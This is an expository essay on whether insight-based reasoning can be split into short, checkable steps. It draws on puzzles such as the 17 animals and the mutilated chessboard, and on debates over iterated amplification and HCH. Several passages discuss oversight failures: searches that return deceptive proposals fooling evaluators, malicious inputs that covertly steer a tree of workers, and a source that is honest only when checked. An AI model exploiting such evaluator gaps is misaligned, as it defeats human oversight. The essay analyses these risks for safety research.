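# Can reasoning that depends on insight be split into short steps that people can check?

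## What insight is, and what it would mean to divide it into steps

In psychology, insight is a change in how a person sees a problem that lets them solve it, often suddenly. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, mostly with small puzzles. More recently, it has become a test case in AI safety, where several proposals for supervising AI systems assume that people can divide hard thinking into short steps, each simple enough for one person to do or check. Nobody knows yet how far that assumption holds for thinking that depends on insight.

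One such puzzle is to put 17 animals into four pens so that every pen holds an odd number.

Most people start with arithmetic. They try 5, 5, 5 and 2, or 7, 5, 3 and 2, and end up with three odd pens and an even one. Moving an animal from the even pen to another makes the first pen odd but the second even. Four odd numbers can't add up to 17, because two odd numbers add up to an even number, so four do too. *Insight with Hands and Things* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Steffensen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 50 psychology students tried the puzzle with pen and paper. None solved it in three minutes, and every sketch showed an attempt at arithmetic. Later, 24 of them had ten more minutes with a stylus and a tablet, and none of them solved it either. Most went on listing odd numbers up to 17 and looking for four that would add up to it. A solver who keeps doing this eventually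 reaches an impasse, where no remaining move seems worth trying.

The solution is to let the pens overlap. If two pens share a strip of ground and one animal stands on it, both pens contain that animal. Pens of 5, 5, 5 and 3 then add up to 18 with only 17 animals, because one is counted twice. Four nested pens with all the animals in the innermost one also work.

The solver's representation of the problem changes between the failed attempts and the solution. A representation is a picture of the problem, made up of its objects, the allowed moves and the goal. A change of representation that brings the solution within reach is a reframing, which psychologists also call restructuring. Each representation has its own problem space, meaning all the states that the moves can reach from the start. In the arithmetic picture of the puzzle, a state is four whole numbers that add up to 17, a move shifts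 an animal from one pen to another, and the goal is four odd numbers. Every state has either one odd pen or three, so a search can reach three, which looks close to a solution, but never four. In the other picture, a state is a layout of fences on a field, a move may push one fence across another, and there are many solutions.

In *Insight Problem Solving*, Batchelder and Alexander (2012) describe an insight problem as one that most people first picture in a way that blocks the solution. They contrast it with a "move problem", in which the start, the moves and the goal are all given. They think a stricter definition would be unproductive and list common traits instead. For example, the solution uses only knowledge that the solver already has, and people who failed to find it usually grasp it quickly once they see it.

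### Two accounts of insight

On one account, insight is a special, largely unconscious process that changes how the solver represents the problem. Vallée-Tourangeau and March, in *Insight Out*, trace this account to Wolfgang Köhler's observations of chimpanzees. One chimpanzee stood still in front of a box, then suddenly tipped it towards a banana hanging out of reach and climbed up. In this account, the solver's picture of the problem does not fit the goal, and the resulting tension sets off unconscious processes that rearrange the picture. The solver becomes aware only of the result. Stellan Ohlsson's theory of representational change is a modern version.

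Followers of the rival account, which they call "business as usual", hold that insight comes from the same deliberate, step-by-step effort as any other problem solving. On this view, the feeling of a breakthrough may be real, but it does not show that a different kind of process produced the solution. In the best-known version, which Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon put forward in 1990, a solver who makes no progress within one problem space begins to search among representations of the problem, much as the solver had searched among moves.

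Working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information while thinking, looked like a way to decide whether insight depends on conscious effort or a special process. If it depends on conscious effort, people with more working memory should solve more insight problems, and they do. Vallée-Tourangeau and March cite a 2018 study by Chuderski and Jastrzębski, with eight hours of testing per person, in which working memory explained more than half of the variance in insight problem solving. This is strong evidence that working memory and insight problem solving are related, but weaker evidence against a special process, since a solver has to keep the problem in mind whatever process rearranges it. Vallée-Tourangeau and March also object that such tests pose riddles in words and give people no objects to handle, so they have to rely entirely on memory. In the animals experiment, 23 students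 built pens from pipe cleaners, and ten reached a full or partial solution. Their working memory was no better than that of the 13 who failed, although with groups this small only a large difference would have shown up.

Whether insight can be written out in steps depends largely on how the solver's representation of the problem changes. A solver who searches among representations can, in principle, record the steps, such as trying numbers, seeing why they fail, and asking what else a pen could be. But if the change happens outside awareness, the solver has nothing to write down for that step.

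### Why supervisors want short steps

Training an AI system requires a way to judge how well it is doing. A program can keep score in a game of Go, and a person can say whether a car is being driven well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks that are too large for either to judge, such as designing a city's transit system. Waiting to see how each design turns out would take ten years. One could train on a quick substitute such as rider satisfaction, but a capable AI might then learn to manipulate the riders who give the ratings.

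Judging the steps of a long project instead of its outcome is appealing because a person can judge ten minutes of work but not ten years of it. Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued for this approach in *The spectrum* (2022), using the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, even though they hadn't watched many similar telescopes succeed or fail. Ought acknowledges in the same essay that the history of machine learning favors training on outcomes. Vision and language systems began with structured parts that people could understand, but networks trained only on results later overtook them.

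### Factored cognition, amplification and HCH

Factored cognition means solving a hard task by dividing it into small, self-contained tasks, done by workers who see little or nothing of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions that a person with a computer can answer in 15 minutes, and asks how much further many such people could get together. Christiano and colleagues give a worked example for the transit case. In shortened form, it is a tree of questions:

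- Which of two transit designs is better?
  - How useful is each design?
    - Which groups of riders does each serve well or badly?
    - How many passengers can each carry on the main routes?
  - What does each cost in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Neither the worker who looks up comparable projects nor the person who checks that worker needs to know that the city is choosing between designs. In a local check, someone judges one step without seeing the rest of the reasoning.

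Amplification lets a person answer a harder question by handing sub-questions to many copies of a helper. In the 2018 paper the helper is the model in training. One round goes as follows:

1. The person receives a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it. The person reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
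4. The model trains on the original question and the final answer, until it can give such answers directly. This step is distillation: training a model to imitate the amplified group.
5. The person starts again, with the improved model as the helper.

At first the model answers at random, so the person ignores it and answers only easy questions. The model learns to answer those, and with its help the person can answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. The process repeats with harder and harder questions. The division need not be efficient, because the model can learn from a group of copies that does only slightly better than a single copy. But OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, states two conditions. The person must be able to do very small pieces of the task, such as judging whether one line in a log file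 looks suspicious, and must be able to identify the clear smaller parts that make up any larger piece.

Distillation also discards the tree. The trained model goes straight from question to answer, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it would often do so by its own method, which treats the problem as a whole. Local checks apply to the work of the group that the model imitates, not to what happens inside the model.

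The experiments were small, and a hand-written program took the person's place in five algorithmic tasks. One task was to apply a given shuffle of up to 64 items as many as 63 times and say where an item ends up. The program repeatedly halved the number of shuffles, since shuffling 2k times is the same as shuffling k times and then k times again, and it added one extra shuffle when the number was odd. Five halvings bring 63 down to 1. With about 7,000 demonstrations of how to split the question, the model learned the task almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, which needed tens of millions of examples. But the researchers had written the halving method into the program, so the useful representation was there from the start. They said that the experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

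HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of amplification. Christiano defined it in a 2016 post that he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Using it amounts to consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. The scheme works only if each Hugh answers what he can and splits up the rest, because a question that every copy passes on unchanged never gets answered. For example, Hugh might decide that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, and give each lemma to a copy to prove. Those copies might need smaller lemmas in turn.

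Each copy has limited time, and readers of the post asked how much that limits what the copies can do. One proposed ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, provided people could also pass along pointers to large documents. The reader replied that one day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that amplification has no ceiling only if there is a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough helpers, memory and time can eventually solve anything that any intelligence could solve, and some people are already above it. Critics have suggested that this could fail for creative insight.

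OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) placed the 2018 paper among "theoretical frameworks and toy problems" and instead tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one directly. By then, according to *What is Ought's research agenda?*, Ought had put its work into Elicit, an AI research assistant. Christiano went on to head the Alignment Research Center and advise the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

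### Finding, stating and checking

Whether people can divide this reasoning into steps depends on three questions: whether people who divide the work can find the reframing, whether someone can put it into words and pass it on, and whether a person who sees one step at a time can check it. The answers can differ, even in the example of the 17 animals.

Suppose the person at the top of the tree, who has to find the insight, is one of the 50 students. She reads the puzzle as arithmetic and asks a helper which four odd numbers add up to 17. The helper, who hasn't been told about the pens, correctly replies that none do, and she reports that the puzzle has no solution. Asking what it takes for an animal to be in a pen might have revealed the overlap, but someone who thinks to ask this has already partly stopped treating the puzzle as arithmetic. She could also give the whole puzzle to many helpers,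 hoping that one solves it. In a second experiment by Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues, 4 of 23 students with a tablet solved it after seeing a picture of hoops and toy animals. At that rate, ten people working independently would have about an 85% chance of at least one success. But all ten would have seen the whole problem, and ten copies of one person would tend to miss the same thing.

The reframing here, that the pens may overlap, is easy to state, but how a solver reached it can be much harder to explain. In the second experiment, 13 of the 24 students who had real hoops and toy cows found the solution. The researchers attribute this to handling the objects, since moving the hoops around could produce an overlap that nobody had planned. A student who solved it that way could tell someone else the answer without having any line of reasoning to share.

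Anyone who sees the finished layout can check it by counting the animals in each pen. The failed arithmetic also passes its local checks, because every sum is right, but its conclusion that the puzzle has no solution is wrong. The mistake is the step from "put into four pens" to "four numbers that add up to 17", which a checker who pictures separate pens will accept. The same checker might well reject the correct solution. Four of the students with pipe cleaners did build overlapping pens, but they counted the shared ground as a fifth pen.

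## The dispute over creative insight in iterated amplification

In spring 2018, Paul Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification could not work. His *Prize for probable problems* (2018) listed flaws he thought might be fatal, starting with the worry that some important parts of thinking are too big for a machine to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to divide safely.

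One reader named creative insight as a possible example of reasoning that is hard to split into short steps. A person thinks about a problem for hours or years, and then a solution pops into their head. The reader guessed that the brain builds and tests different ways of thinking about the problem and uses them to guide a search. But people can't observe this process in themselves, so they don't know how to split it into tasks for helpers. The reader suggested that Ought include creative insight in its experiments, but the prize money went to other criticisms.

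### Search in place of insight

Christiano gave his main answer later that year in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the scheme left too much open and that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another worse. A commenter compared the workers in HCH to alchemists, who passed on their best lessons but could build only on what one person can absorb in a lifetime. The commenter thought that cutting that lifetime from 30 years to 30 minutes would make the limit much tighter, but that a week might be long enough.

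Christiano replied that the group could search for the solution instead of reproducing the insight. Helpers produce a huge number of proposals, perhaps just whatever comes to mind, and an evaluator decides which are good. In the puzzle of the 17 animals, thousands of helpers could each draw some fences on a field, and none of them would need to think of overlapping the pens on purpose. Nearly all the drawings would fail, but anyone could recognize one that worked by counting the animals in each pen.

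The evaluator can also be a tree of workers, much larger than the search. People then have to divide the evaluation rather than the insight. Christiano himself warned that a powerful search may turn up a proposal that fools the evaluator. He thought the most interesting question was whether workers who each see very little can evaluate proposals securely. Evaluation may require further searches, which need their own evaluators. He expected each search to be easier than the one before, so that the chain would end, but he offered no proof.

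### How reliable the evaluator has to be

Suppose that each proposal is right with probability p. The search then needs about 1/p tries to find a right one. Suppose also that the evaluator accepts every right proposal, and accepts a wrong one with probability f. The share of accepted proposals that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

An evaluator that rarely passes wrong proposals can still accept mostly wrong ones if right proposals are rare enough. For example, one proposal in a million might be right, and the evaluator might pass one wrong proposal in 10,000. From a billion proposals, it would then accept the 1,000 right ones and about 100,000 wrong ones, so only about 1% of the accepted proposals would be right.

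| Wrong proposals that the evaluator accepts | Wrong ones accepted, per billion proposals | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in a million | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 10 | about 99% |

To reach 99%, f has to be about a hundredth of p, so if an insight is ten times rarer, the evaluator has to be ten times more reliable.

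For some problems, such an evaluator takes little computation. *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (Shalyt, Kalisch and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on formulas for mathematical constants, which a computer can check numerically. A wrong formula matches eight digits by luck about once in 100 million times, and a computer can compare hundreds of digits. But a wrong formula can also match many digits for a mathematical reason. The number e^(π√163) has twelve nines in a row after its decimal point, so a check to twelve places would pass it as a whole number. It isn't one, and number theory explains why it comes so close.

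Combining evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Two evaluators who each pass one wrong proposal in 10,000 will both pass only one in 100 million if their errors are independent. If a tenth of the wrong proposals that fool the first also fool the second, both will pass one in 100,000, and only about 9% of the accepted proposals will be right. In HCH, where copies of one person share blind spots, a second evaluator helps only by looking at different parts of the proposal or asking different questions about it.

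The formula also assumes that the evaluator never rejects a correct proposal, which is doubtful for insight problems. An evaluator who pictures separate pens may reject a proposal that uses overlapping ones. If the evaluator accepts only one correct proposal in ten, the search takes ten times as long, and the 1% in the first row of the table drops to 0.1%.

Deception is worse, because f is only an average over the wrong proposals that the search produces. Suppose one proposal in a billion is wrong but so persuasive that the evaluator scores it above every right one, and the search keeps whatever scores highest. After ten million tries, the search has almost certainly found a right proposal and has a 1% chance of having found a deceptive one. After ten billion tries, it has almost certainly found a deceptive one and returns it, so the extra searching has made the answer worse.

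Dividing the evaluation among many workers doesn't remove this risk. According to a comment that won $3,000 of Christiano's prize, a network of workers can carry out any computation, even if each sees very little. A malicious input could therefore in effect program the whole group without showing any one worker anything suspicious. William Saunders added that limiting what each worker sees may make such inputs harder to notice.

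### The cost of searching

The reader who had asked about insight thought that search would fail earlier than this, because there would be too many possibilities to check. Finding an idea through 20 unguided yes-or-no choices means searching about a million possibilities, and 40 choices means about a trillion. The reader expected developers who let an AI system learn its own ways of searching to succeed first. A commenter on Yudkowsky's critique added that a good rule of thumb can steer a search away from dangerous proposals as well as useless ones, and that brute-force search loses both benefits.

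Christiano agreed that search only turns the problem of finding a good solution into one of evaluating it securely. On the computation required, he pointed to distillation, saying that the group can be slow if the model that learns from it is fast. He compared amplification to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. AlphaZero explores a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a network to imitate the result, and then uses the network to search deeper. If what the network has learned cuts the options worth trying at each choice from 2 to 1.2 on average, 40 choices leave about 1,500 possibilities instead of a trillion.

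The reader then constructed a case in which this doesn't work. A model searches for a string of zeros and ones that fits some given data. While practicing on short strings, it learns that the first digit almost always depends on a simple property of the data. A person who has to find a longer string then asks one copy of the model for a string that starts with 0 and another for one that starts with 1. Both questions already fix the first digit, so the rule saves no time. The person can't apply the rule either, because they can't see what the model has learned. Another participant suggested first asking the model how likely each branch is to contain a solution. The reader replied that this works only for rules of a certain form, and that the person has to know the form. The other participant conceded that some rules might not carry over, but thought that enough would.

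Neither side had an experiment to support its view. The comparison with AlphaZero also leaves out what makes insight problems hard, because the rules of Go define what counts as a move. A model that gets better at splitting 17 into four whole numbers is still searching a space that contains no solution. Somebody has to propose drawing fences, or a random search has to be wide enough to include that idea.

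Christiano also said he wanted only to match particular methods of machine learning, so he didn't mind if amplification failed at tasks those methods couldn't solve. The reader found it hard to say which tasks this excluded, because a capable learner could learn to use any other technique.

### Wide state

The commenter who had objected to brute force also doubted that short-lived workers could hand over what they knew. The state of a piece of work is everything a solver has to keep in mind to take the next step. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, the state is one table of numbers. A worker can take the table, carry out a step and pass the updated table on. The commenter thought creative science has "wide" state, which includes what people have tried, what they made of it, and how one approach affects another. If nobody can compress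 all that, each scientist with a week to live might spend the whole week catching up.

Ought described the same constraint in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker in a chain can leave notes for the next, as long as there is time to write and read them.

Christiano proposed spreading the state over many workers instead of giving all of it to one. If a theory has to satisfy two conditions, one worker can be responsible for the first and another for the second. He called it an open question whether this works in general. A worker who needs a result from another branch of the tree can rerun that whole branch as a sub-question. This is very slow, but Christiano did not require the group to be fast.

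Christiano also asked for an example of knowledge that cannot be distributed across a group in this way. Yudkowsky had once offered calculus. Christiano answered that anything people can formalize can be distributed, because workers can pass the formal statements around and apply the rules one at a time. In his view, intuition only gets a person to the same conclusion sooner.

This answer explains how to state and check an idea better than it explains how to find one. Mathematicians used calculus for more than a century before they made it rigorous, and a group that can share only formal knowledge still needs someone to formalize its ideas. Christiano saw a different risk, that people who apply rules to symbols they don't understand may not notice that the theory they are working out is itself pursuing a goal. Critics often used an extreme example: if each person acts as a single transistor,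 the group can run any program, including a dangerous AI, without anyone in it knowing what it is computing.

Some skills may never be put into formal statements. A translator's ability lies in a trained brain and may work only when that brain gets whole sentences. No series of small questions will extract it. Christiano accepted this argument, which he credited to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals. The group would have to learn the skill again from data. He thought the real test was whether people who had never acquired the skill could, with enough helpers, work out how to learn it.

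### The step that stays inside one person

However finely a group divides a problem, each worker has to use the answers that come back. Rafael Harth's *Intuition* argues that this step can't be divided, because it happens inside one person's head. In Harth's view, people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards, and intuition isn't a special way of thinking. Someone who catches a ball has no access to the calculation that put their hand in the right place, and someone who just knows that eight times five is forty has no access to how they got the answer.

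Harth calls these hidden operations cognitive primitives, a term he took from another researcher. Experts have more powerful primitives than beginners do. For example, a strong chess player can look at a position and sense who is winning. Primitives like that usually take years of examples to build, far longer than the hour a worker has. A group can start with experts, but it can't add much to the primitives they already have.

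Later in the same series, Harth compared a worker in HCH with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both split problems up, but the lone thinker can alternate between asking and answering questions millions of times, and each answer improves the next question. In Harth's simple model, each answer increases understanding by a fixed fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)^t. If a worker asks 20 questions and gains 10% from each, the worker's understanding grows by a factor of 6.7. A lone thinker who gains a thousandth as much from each question needs about 19,000 questions to catch up. At five seconds a question, the lone thinker overtakes the worker after little more than a day.

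This argument depends heavily on the fixed fraction. If returns diminish, far less can be achieved in a hundred years. The observation behind the model is harder to dismiss. When Harth is stuck, he wants another angle on the problem, not the answer to a sub-question. He is at an impasse, and a reframing is a way out. A worker could ask helpers for the best way to think about the problem, but Harth saw no reason to expect that question to be easier than the original.

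Harth was more hopeful about checking. He split a short proof in linear algebra into seven claims, one of which is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this without knowing what the proof is about, though they couldn't have found the proof. He therefore preferred debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, at least where one side can find the flaw in the other's argument.

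### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Iterated amplification rests on the factored cognition hypothesis, which AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. The hypothesis holds that a tree of questions, with a short piece of human reasoning at each node, can solve arbitrarily complex tasks. A hard test would be to ask people who know no differential geometry to solve the last problem in a textbook on it, giving each person ten minutes, too little time to read the book. Harth estimated an 85% chance that Ought would fail at something like this, even with 30 minutes per person. One reply was that hardly anyone expected a small group to succeed without further tricks, such as automating the decomposition. If so, amplification might still work at a scale too large to test with people, which makes the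 hypothesis difficult to refute.

Shah argued against the hypothesis with the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, in a passage that Harth quotes. When asked how he had solved a problem, Ramanujan would say that he saw the answer had to be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him. Shah said this did not sound very decomposable.

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes the problem behind the story. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solves the problem for streets of any length.

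The solution takes only a few lines to write out:

1. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2.
2. Setting the two equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2.
3. With a = 2n + 1 and b = 2x, this becomes a² − 2b² = 1, an example of Pell's equation.
4. The continued fraction for √2 yields the solutions, as the fractions a/b: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on.
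5. The last of these gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the required range.

Zhu accepted that people can verify Ramanujan's results in short steps. He doubted that such steps could reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to those results, since he knew of no later mathematician who reasoned in the same style.

A commenter thought the legend exaggerated Ramanujan's flash of insight, because an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation here within a minute, and the link from there to continued fractions is standard. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believed Ramanujan had worked out every step. In the most famous story, Ramanujan remarked from his hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways. According to Berndt, Ramanujan had written that down years earlier, before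 he came to Cambridge.

If the commenter is right, Ramanujan's insight was ordinary recognition built on a great deal of practice. That makes it less mysterious, but it doesn't help a worker who has ten minutes and has never heard of Pell's equation. The worker could check all five lines but couldn't write the third, because that requires already knowing where it leads.

A group could also trust someone like Ramanujan without understanding his reasoning, by checking his past claims and relying on his record for new ones. This works if the source is honest, but a source that tells the truth only when others can check would build up the same record.

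### Bureaucracies and teams

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the idea of dividing problems this way, in a piece he described as deliberately one-sided. He wrote that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy, and that real bureaucracies are bad at thinking even though most of the people in them mean well. He argued that a business owner who also knows contract law will usually get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because so much gets lost when the two communicate. He also pointed to Ought's relay experiments, in which programmers passed a problem along in short shifts and mostly failed to build on each other's work.

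Wentworth also worried about which messages get passed up such a tree. A worker far down might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each worker passes it up, whether or not it is true. In a big enough tree, the most persuasive messages reach the top, so the evaluator problem arises even without a malicious searcher.

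Shah disagreed, arguing that copies of one AI model should have less office politics because they have no careers to protect. Developers also need to work out an elaborate way of cooperating only once and can then give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And if each copy can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2^100 members, about 10^30, which could use strategies that no human organization has tried. Wei Dai, though skeptical of HCH, added that economists trace many failures of organizations to conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have.

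Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation and thought people should test it. He gave less weight to the other points. In his experience, start-ups of about 20 people with shared goals still had trouble coordinating, and bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He agreed that production lines divide work well, and was more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. But a plan to align AI by dividing problems has to divide nearly all of them, and one part that nobody can divide may be enough to make the plan fail.

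An engineer who had worked on many design teams gave the reply that bears most directly on insight. The engineer wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of the whole. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, or to realize that the customer needs something slightly different. A worker whose task is "fix the laser" can't find that solution, and a person who checks only the work on the laser won't notice that it's missing.

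The argument came up again in a discussion of whether people can safely hand alignment research over to AI. One proposal was that many simulated researchers with three months each might produce what a single researcher would produce in six months. A critic objected that some computations have to happen in sequence. Two layers of simple logic can perform any calculation on yes-or-no inputs, but they may need an enormous number of parts. For example, one person can find out whether an odd number of 40 switches are on by walking along the row and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even. The standard two-layer version lists every combination with an odd number of switches on, about 550 billion in all.

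Passing the work from one researcher to the next avoids the explosion only if the notes can include everything that matters. For the switches, a single word is enough. The critic expected many problems to need far more than short-lived workers can hand over. The proposal's author replied that amplification had only been an illustration. He expected developers to train AI agents to improve their views over time as reasonable people do, with humans judging whether the agents seem to be doing so.

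## The mutilated chessboard: a reframing that is hard to find and easy to check

The philosopher Max Black posed the mutilated chessboard puzzle in 1946. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. The solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, can cover the board. Unusually for an insight problem, mathematicians have also studied how long a solution must be when only one simple kind of step is allowed.

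Most people start by laying dominoes, on a real board or in their heads, and keep ending up with squares they can't cover. No covering exists, and the colors of the board explain why:

1. Opposite corners have the same color, say white. Without them, the board has 30 white squares and 32 black ones.
2. Neighboring squares always differ in color, so every domino covers one white square and one black one, wherever it lies.
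3. The 31 dominoes would therefore cover 31 white squares and 31 black ones, but the board doesn't have 31 of each.

In the first representation, a state is a partly covered board and a move lays a domino. In the second, a state is the number of white squares and the number of black squares still uncovered. These numbers start at 30 and 32, and every move lowers both by one. The difference stays at two, so they can't both reach 0.

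The puzzle works equally well on a plain grid without colors. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made it his main example in *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999). He defined a solution as creative if it involves concepts that are absent from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. The definition applies to the solution itself, regardless of who finds it or how difficult they find it.

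### How people come to use the colors

Kaplan and Simon, who described insight as a search among representations, tested the idea on this puzzle in their 1990 paper *In Search of Insight*. They varied how strongly the board suggested that its squares come in two kinds. One group got a blank grid, another got a colored one, and two more got a grid with a word in each square, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter", alternating as the colors do. The "bread" and "butter" group was the fastest and needed the fewest hints, and the blank-grid group was the slowest. "Bread" and "butter" suggest a pair, and they are odd enough to make a solver wonder why they are there, while colors on a chessboard look like decoration.

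The participants thought aloud. They typically spent a long time trying to cover the board before they looked for another approach. Noticing what their failed attempts had in common helped, for example that the leftover squares always had the same color. Kaplan and Simon concluded that the space of possible representations is too large to search blindly, and that looking for such invariants makes the search manageable.

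If they are right, a solver can write down much of the route to the reframing, which is to try, fail, compare the failures, and ask what they share. Comparing the failures requires someone to see several of them together. In a tree of workers who each get one attempt, nobody does this unless a worker is asked to. People thinking aloud can report only what they are aware of, so these transcripts can't rule out an unconscious process that made the leftover squares stand out.

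In *When the solution is on the doorstep* (Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, 2019), chess players solved the puzzle more often than people who didn't play, but they reported a weaker "Aha!" experience. Both groups also tried the eight-coin problem, which requires moving two of eight coins so that every coin touches exactly three others. Chess knowledge doesn't help with this problem, and the players struggled about as much as the non-players and felt the same degree of insight.

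So the same solution can require a leap of insight from one person and be almost routine recall for another. This is encouraging for divided work, because a group can include someone who knows what the others don't. But whoever assembles the group has to guess which knowledge will matter. The word "chessboard" is a clue to which kind of expert to call, but the eight-coin problem offers no such clue.

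### Checking the color argument in full

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows a fixed rule. These are the strictest possible local checks, because they require no understanding of what the proof is about. In 1964, McCarthy proposed the mutilated chessboard as a challenge for automated reasoning, and several researchers later wrote out the color argument in enough detail for a program to check.

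In *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, Paulson formalized the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can fill in routine steps. He defined a tiling by two rules. The empty set is a tiling, and adding a domino to a tiling gives another tiling if the new domino doesn't overlap any already there. A square in row i and column j is white if i + j is even and black if it is odd. The central step shows by induction that every tiling covers equally many white and black squares, since the empty tiling covers none of either and each new domino adds one of each.

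Paulson also had to prove facts that people usually take for granted, including that a complete chessboard has as many white squares as black ones, which he showed by tiling it with dominoes, and that the board is finite. The argument fails on an infinite board. For example, if a single row starts at a left edge and goes on forever, dominoes can still cover it after its first square is removed, because each domino can shift one square to the right.

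Paulson wrote that anybody can grasp the color argument instantly, but he needed a couple of hours to find a machine proof that a domino covers one square of each color. It was also surprisingly hard to prove that removing two white squares leaves fewer white squares. The original version took him just under 24 working hours. The finished script has 13 theorems and fewer than 120 lines, compared with more than 500 lines in another researcher's earlier version. An ordinary computer of the time checked it in 8.5 seconds.

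Paulson attributed the short script to a good choice of definitions, but Isabelle can't check whether those definitions match the puzzle. If his two rules had described something other than covering a board with dominoes, every step could still have been valid. A person has to check that, as with noticing that "put into four pens" doesn't mean "four numbers that add up to 17".

### Covering the board one domino at a time

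The workers in HCH could settle the puzzle without thinking of colors. The person at the top finds the first uncovered square, reading left to right and top to bottom. The squares above it and to its left are covered or missing, so a domino on this square can only extend to the right or down. She gives each possibility to a helper and asks whether dominoes can cover the rest. The helpers do the same with the next uncovered square. After at most 31 levels, every branch has reached a square that no domino can cover, and the helpers pass the answer "no" back up the tree.

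Each piece of this work is easy to do and check. But with two choices at each level, the tree may have up to 2^31 branches, about two billion. For a 20 by 20 board without its corners, the limit is 2^199, or nearly 10^60.

Helpers who get the same question can share one answer, which greatly reduces the work. The answer depends only on which square comes next and which of the following n squares are already covered. An n by n board therefore has at most n² × 2^n different questions, or 16,384 for the ordinary board and about 420 million for the 20 by 20 one. This number still more than doubles each time n increases by one. The helpers also get only a "no", without a reason that would apply to other boards, so they have to start again for a 22 by 22 board.

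### Simple steps and a very long proof

Mathematicians have proved that, for one kind of step, no arrangement of equally small steps can avoid this growth.

The proof concerns the puzzle as stated for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) describes the usual translation. Each possible domino position gets a variable, which is true if a domino lies there. The conditions are clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". For each square, one clause requires at least one domino to cover it, and other clauses forbid any two dominoes from covering it together. The mutilated 8-by-8 board needs 108 variables and 344 clauses.

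Resolution is a proof system with a single rule. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, the rule drops both and joins what is left. Take a corner that is still on the board. Either a horizontal domino or a vertical one has to cover it:

- "horizontal domino or vertical domino".

The vertical domino would also cover the square below the corner, so it can't be there together with another domino, D, that covers the same square:

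- "no vertical domino or no D".

Resolution combines the two into a new clause:

- "horizontal domino or no D".

Anyone can confirm this by reading two short lines, without knowing that they describe a chessboard. A proof that the puzzle is impossible keeps combining clauses until it reaches an empty one, which can't be true.

Dantchev and Riis (2001), in *Planar tautologies hard for resolution*, proved that every resolution proof for a board of 2n by 2n squares needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed positive number c, once n is large enough. Adding a fixed number of rows and columns therefore doubles this lower bound, and the proofs soon become too long for any computer. The result settled a conjecture McCarthy made in 1964. Michael Alekhnovich published another exponential lower bound in 2004.

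SAT solvers have difficulty with quite small boards. The 2018 SAT Competition included boards from 15 by 15 to 20 by 20, and Heule and colleagues report that no solver solved the two largest within 5,000 seconds. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the solver Kissat produces a proof with more than 65 million clauses for the 20 by 20 board.

The lower bound applies to one formal system, resolution. People don't reason that way, and the theorem doesn't measure how hard it is for a person to think of the colors. For divided work, it shows only that if the rules allow workers certain kinds of step and no others, there may be no short argument for them to find, however well they organize the work and however easy each step is to check.

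### A proof that can count

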